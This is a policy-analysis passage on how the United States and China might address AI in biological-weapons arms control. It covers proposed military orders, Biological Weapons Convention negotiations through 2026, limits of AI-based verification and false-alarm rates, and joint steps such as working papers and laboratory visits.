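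China does not appear to have a comparable public text. Its 2021 position paper on military AI called for restraint and respect for international law but did not address biology specifically. The army may well have internal rules, since the Biosecurity Law provides for them. Such rules might restrain Chinese officers, but they cannot reassure their American counterparts while they remain unpublished.

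Each leader could fill this gap without a new law. Trump could issue a presidential memorandum, and Xi could issue an order as chairman of the Central Military Commission. The following text is again the author's own:

> No member of the armed forces or intelligence services may use artificial intelligence to design, develop or produce a biological or toxin weapon. Any project that uses artificial intelligence to predict or design harmful traits in a biological agent needs written approval from a named office, which must record the project's protective purpose.

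The first sentence repeats the existing ban for the people most able to break it. The second would change daily work, because a laboratory director would need a signature before starting and an auditor could later ask to see it. A leader who wanted a weapon could still have the office approve the work under a false description, but more people would have to sign a false record or keep quiet about it.

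The whole order should be public. If either government attached a secret exception, like the one for research into "offensive aspects" in Nixon's 1969 order, the public part would be misleading. Both militaries would probably resist publishing their procedures. They might accept a compromise in which each government publishes the ban and the name of the approving office but keeps the list of approved projects secret.

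## What could the two governments do about AI at the Biological Weapons Convention?

The United States and China could submit a joint paper on AI, or open laboratories to each other, without other countries' approval. Collective decisions under the treaty need the consent of all 189 parties, and Russia and Iran have often withheld theirs. President Trump promised in September 2025 to build an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, but his officials have not explained how it would work. AI could help compare what governments report with what their scientists publish, but it could not determine the purpose of a laboratory's work.

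### How the members make decisions

The BWC has no organization of its own. Its members hold a review conference about every five years and a shorter meeting each December. The Implementation Support Unit, a handful of UN officials in Geneva, prepares the meetings and collects the yearly CBM forms. Cost estimates in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) imply that the treaty costs about $2 million a year to run.

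Some governments regard the consensus rule as the foundation of international cooperation, while others complain that it gives every country a veto.

The 2022 review conference set up a working group to address seven topics: scientific cooperation, new technology, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national laws, help for countries under attack, and the treaty's organization and finances. It also asked the group to design two permanent bodies, one to help members use biology peacefully and one to advise them on science.

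| Meeting | Date | Result or task |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth session of the working group | August 2025 | Discussed a single draft text |
| Seventh session | December 2025 | Agreed on about half of the draft; missed the target of finishing in 2025 |
| Annual meeting of members | 15 December 2025 | Closed on its first day after Russian objections |
| Eighth session | February 2026 | About 75 percent of the draft agreed, formally or informally |
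| Ninth session | August 2026 | About 93.5 percent agreed, formally or informally |
| Tenth and last scheduled session | 7–11 December 2026 | Finish the report |
| Annual meeting of members | 14–16 December 2026 | Set the dates of the review conference |
| Tenth Review Conference | 2027 | Decide what to do with the report |

The group is further from success than the percentages make it look. Governments have accepted each paragraph only on condition that they accept the whole report, and have left the hardest subjects until last. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out the dispute over exports, in which some countries want easier access to biological technology and others insist on their right to refuse a sale. Delegates also disagree about whether the new bodies must work by consensus and how much the annual meetings may decide.

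Iran and Russia have raised the most objections. A week before the August session, their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums, including the BWC. Russia has prevented any real debate at the annual meetings three years in a row by objecting to the rules on observers. When it objected in December 2025, about a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported it.

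CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement. Some delegates already wonder whether a different forum would work better, and Guthrie, who writes the bulletin, thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice. The last session opened on 7 December with a video address by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports his warning that AI could dramatically increase the danger from biological weapons.

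### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" and said many countries were continuing dangerous research. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. Zanders, who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, writes in *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026) that neither the White House nor the State Department published an accompanying plan.

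The announcement was surprising because the United States had rejected the draft protocol in 2001 and had mostly avoided the subject of verification since. Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*), but this did not commit Russia to anything, and three months later its diplomats again blocked the annual meeting. China's white paper that November repeated its call for a binding protocol, a demand that a US-run AI system would not meet.

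American officials said nothing more in public for over two months. On 15 December they held a lunchtime event in Geneva, with Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, as the main speaker. According to the official flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the event would begin with the question "What exactly is AI?" and discuss how AI could help against biological weapons.

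DiNanno suggested AI could help governments fill in their CBM forms, notice worrying research, watch supply chains, detect an attack early and trace it to its source. He also mentioned better synthesis screening. These are reasonable uses, but most of them would help a government protect itself or manage its own laboratories, not show whether another government was keeping the treaty. When he discussed verification in his last paragraph, he asked for "new thinking" and did not mention AI. According to The Trench, the panel sidestepped an audience member's questions about how to test such a system and keep people's trust in it.

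CBW Events (2025) took DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level political attention, since officials of his rank seldom attend BWC meetings. But the United States submitted no working paper explaining the idea at the December session. When the August 2026 session opened, delegates had only one paper, from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities.

Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued shortly before the Geneva event that experts were paying too much attention to the technology. He agreed that AI could not solve the verification problem, but thought it mattered more that Trump had shown interest in a treaty the United States had long declined to strengthen. He wanted other members to mention the speech at every opportunity and then offer Trump projects that suited his foreign policy. The United States could, for example, supply poorer members with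 American AI for medical research and CBM reporting. This would help it meet its obligation under Article X to share biology for peaceful purposes and also win customers for American technology.

Fluegel was right that the speech gave diplomats a starting point, and to warn that the chance to use it might soon pass. In 2026 American delegates tried to narrow the verification talks, as described below, and there is little public sign that they developed the AI proposal. His suggested incentive would also be awkward for a joint initiative, because Beijing has no reason to help spread American AI. The two governments could avoid this problem by offering tools from both countries, or models that anyone can download and inspect, and letting each member choose.

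### What could AI check?

A realistic AI system would analyze documents and images and would not require laboratory visits. The Georgetown Security Studies Review describes this as one of the most immediate uses of AI for the BWC.

The CBM forms are the obvious place to start. By 9 December 2025, 117 governments had filed for that year, a record for the sixth year in a row. The forms arrive in several languages, and few officials regularly read other countries' forms. Software could translate them, compare each with the previous year's and list what had changed or disappeared. A diplomat from a small country could then ask an informed question without spending a month reading the files. But most filings are closed to the public, so members would have to decide who may run the software on them.

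The next step would be to compare the forms with scientific papers and patents. If an army institute had published ten papers on toxins and its government had left the work off its form, the software could list those papers as evidence of the omission. The State Department has made a similar complaint about Chinese military institutes. AI would let any government look for such gaps in every country's forms, including those of the United States.

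A secret program would publish little, but missing publications can themselves be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. Software could search for similar gaps in the publication records of thousands of biologists. Most gaps would have innocent explanations, since scientists also retire, change subjects or join companies that keep their results private.

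Purchase records could show whether a laboratory bought more than its declared work required. Some customs records and government tenders are public, but suppliers and governments hold most of the useful data and have good reasons not to share it. A weapons program could also buy through an ordinary vaccine company.

Satellite images would add the least, because they cannot show what people are growing indoors, and a small laboratory fits into almost any building. They can show new construction, a guarded fence or an unusually large power supply, which might have helped detect the huge plants of the Soviet program.

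The software would then combine these clues and rank the sites for human analysts. Each entry should include its sources, so that an analyst can see the missing line or the unexplained purchase order and judge whether it matters. A suspicion score alone would be much less useful, because nobody could dispute it or offer an innocent explanation.

This also affects whether governments would trust the system. Guthrie points out in CBW Events that people usually cannot see how an AI model reached its answer, and that a shared system trained on classified information might leak it. Chinese officials would probably treat a list of suspects from an American model as the work of American intelligence. *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos 2025), which Emma Ohlson of Pace University read to a UN committee, argued that governments had a responsibility to pursue verification, including with AI,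 in a way that reinforced confidence and cooperation. To do this, each country could run its own model on the same public documents and compare the results with the other's. Officials could then check whether an institute was missing from a form without having to trust the other side's software.

A cheating government could use AI too. It could have a model draft forms, papers and purchase records that agree with one another, and test them on detection software before filing them.

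### Why most alarms would be false

Violations are rare, so even an accurate AI system would mostly flag innocent sites. Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 sites around the world could do weapons work and ten of them do. A system that flags 90 percent of violators and 5 percent of innocent sites would flag nine violators and about 1,000 innocent sites, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged sites would be a violator.

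Checking the flagged sites against other kinds of evidence would help. The table shows what happens if the system flags sites using scientific papers, then rechecks them against purchases and finally against satellite images, with the same error rates each time.

| Evidence used | Violators still flagged | Innocent sites still flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
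| Papers and purchases | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| Papers, purchases and images | 7.3 | 2.5 | 74% |

The last row assumes that the errors are unrelated, but in practice they would often occur together. An army institute that makes anthrax vaccine publishes on a dangerous germ, buys equipment for growing it and works behind a guarded fence, so it would look suspicious in all three kinds of evidence for the same innocent reason. A well-hidden program might look harmless in all three.

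Nobody knows the true error rates either. To measure them, engineers would need to test the software on many confirmed weapons programs, but there are only a few, most of them decades old.

False alarms would also give governments material for accusations. In 2022 Russia based its case against the United States partly on a patent and on lists of germs in Ukrainian laboratories. A government that wanted to embarrass a rival could publish the most alarming entries from a list of a thousand without looking for an explanation.

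The software can find a discrepancy, but only people with access to the site can determine its cause. An official might first send the other government a written question, then ask for a meeting under Article V if the answer was poor. If doubts remained, someone would have to visit the laboratory, read its records and talk to its staff. Even then, visitors might not learn the purpose of the work, which determines whether the convention prohibits it under the general purpose criterion. AI could reduce the number of sites worth asking about, but members would still need to agree on who may ask and when a government must admit visitors.

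### Who wants a binding protocol?

China and Russia say they want a legally binding protocol with verification. The United States says it wants effective verification but is reluctant to promise that the result will be binding.

| Government | Stated position | Recent conduct |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New thinking that leads to "effective verification measures" | Proposed in February 2026 to limit verification to Articles I and II; questioned the words "legally-binding" in August |
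| China | Negotiate a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism | Repeated this demand in its white paper of November 2025 |
| Russia | The same protocol, according to its 2021 joint statement with China | Blocked debate at the 2025 annual meeting; wants CBM forms to cover military laboratories abroad |

Many delegations told the United States in February that verification should cover more than the ban and the destruction of old stocks, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Some want it to include Article X, on sharing technology. The American proposal makes some practical sense, because an inspector can look for signs of a weapon but would struggle to decide whether a country had shared enough technology. But it would leave out Article III, which forbids helping anyone else acquire these weapons, and a government could misuse an AI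 model to give that help.

Some delegations argue that no voluntary system can verify anything, while others would combine binding rules with voluntary measures. The combination is more practical for AI, since governments could begin comparing public documents long before they finished negotiating a treaty. A purely voluntary system would still fail when it mattered most, because a government with something to hide would decline to answer.

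It is unclear how much Russia wants the protocol it supports. At the December 2025 session, its delegates proposed more changes to the draft than anyone else. Guthrie, who watched the session in person, could not tell whether they were trying to improve the text or use up time.

The convention's members have agreed that the 2027 conference should create a new working group on compliance and verification, open to all of them. Early plans gave it 20 working days a year, at a cost of about $600,000. In August, delegates settled almost all the remaining points on what it could discuss by borrowing language from Article I. The argument over binding measures could still delay the group. The draft used a phrase from 2022, "possible legally-binding measures". After consulting the delegations in February, a Dutch diplomat concluded that the original paragraph was still the best basis for an agreement.

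The United States and China could usefully defend that phrase together. The word "possible" would avoid committing the United States in advance, and "legally-binding" would keep China's goal on the agenda. Any other party could still object, but Russia would find it harder to reject a phrase that China had publicly accepted.

### Steps the two governments could take by themselves

Any BWC member can submit a working paper, and several often sign one together, as India and the United States did in December 2024. A joint US–China paper on AI would need no other member's approval, though officials in either capital could stop it. American intelligence agencies might not want to reveal the kinds of clues they look for, and the Chinese military might not want to answer questions about its institutes.

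The paper would be most useful if it reported an experiment. Each government could run its own software on both countries' CBM forms and on the published work of, say, five institutes on each side. They would then exchange lists of discrepancies, respond to them and report how many had innocent explanations. The results would replace some of the invented numbers in the example above with real ones, though they would not prove that either country was complying. The experiment would also give the two governments a reason to discuss military laboratories without first accusing each other.

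They could present the paper at the 2027 conference. If relations worsened before then, experts outside government could produce a smaller version using public documents. Some of them already work together. An unofficial dialogue run by INHR, a Geneva group, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, produced *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*. The document recommends that governments reaffirm the norm against creating biological weapons and consider giving BWC members expert advice on the dangers of AI. Its backers include Tianjin University's biosafety center, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

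Voluntary visits to biodefense laboratories would be harder. Either defense ministry could refuse, and members of Congress might object to showing Chinese officers around an American military laboratory. Russia could not prevent the visits, though it might demand to join them. Each side could begin by inviting the other to one laboratory that nobody has accused of wrongdoing, perhaps with observers from a third country.

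During the August 2025 session, some delegations suggested practice inspections as preparation for the new verification group. If Washington and Beijing described their visits this way, neither would have to present them as a reply to an accusation. The visitors could test how much access they needed to answer a question prompted by software, such as why a laboratory had bought a larger fermenter (a tank for growing microbes), but they would learn nothing about undeclared sites. The visits to Russia and the United States in the 1990s suggest that Washington and Beijing should agree on rules for sampling, records and neighboring buildings before the first team arrives, and leave private companies out of the visits.

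### Steps that need everyone's agreement

The treaty's planned science advisory body is the most natural place to address AI. Under the draft, a large review group would include experts from all interested members, and a committee of up to 25 would write its reports. Smaller temporary groups could study particular subjects and would normally begin work at 60 days' notice. In August, delegates agreed that the body would report every year, which matters for AI because models change a lot between review conferences.

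China and Russia supported an advisory committee in their *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021), and the United States co-sponsored a 2024 paper about holding a special conference to set up the new bodies. But any party could block the science body, either directly or by rejecting the report that contains it. Some members want its experts to report by consensus, which could let one government's expert suppress an unwelcome finding. The United States has opposed language on balancing the experts by region and gender.

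If the body survives, the two governments could each nominate a specialist to it and ask it to study AI first. Members would have a common account of what biological models can do, written by people from rival countries. The body would not investigate anyone, and its experts would know little about classified military work. Its reports could still show the verification group which kinds of computer work deserve attention.

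The two governments could also propose a sentence on AI for the final declaration of the 2027 conference. One possible text, again the author's own, is:

> The Conference reaffirms that Article I prohibits the development of biological and toxin weapons by any means, including with the help of artificial intelligence.

This would be an understanding among all the parties, so it would carry legal weight that a statement by two of them lacks. But a single objection would be enough to remove it. Iran argued in December 2025 that new developments in biology with a significant chemical side fall outside the BWC, so it might resist a sentence that covered toxins designed with AI. Russia might ask for a passage on overseas laboratories in return for its agreement, which Washington would refuse. The Trump administration could also have second thoughts about any UN text that appeared to regulate AI.

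The sentence could fail even if no government objected to its content, because it would normally belong in the article-by-article review that Russia refused to accept in 2022. The American and Chinese delegations should therefore plan to read it out as a joint statement if it fails, and invite other governments to sign. Thirty-nine countries signed the 2024 paper on a special conference, but not Russia, China or Iran. A joint US–China text could attract governments from both camps, and no single country could delete it.
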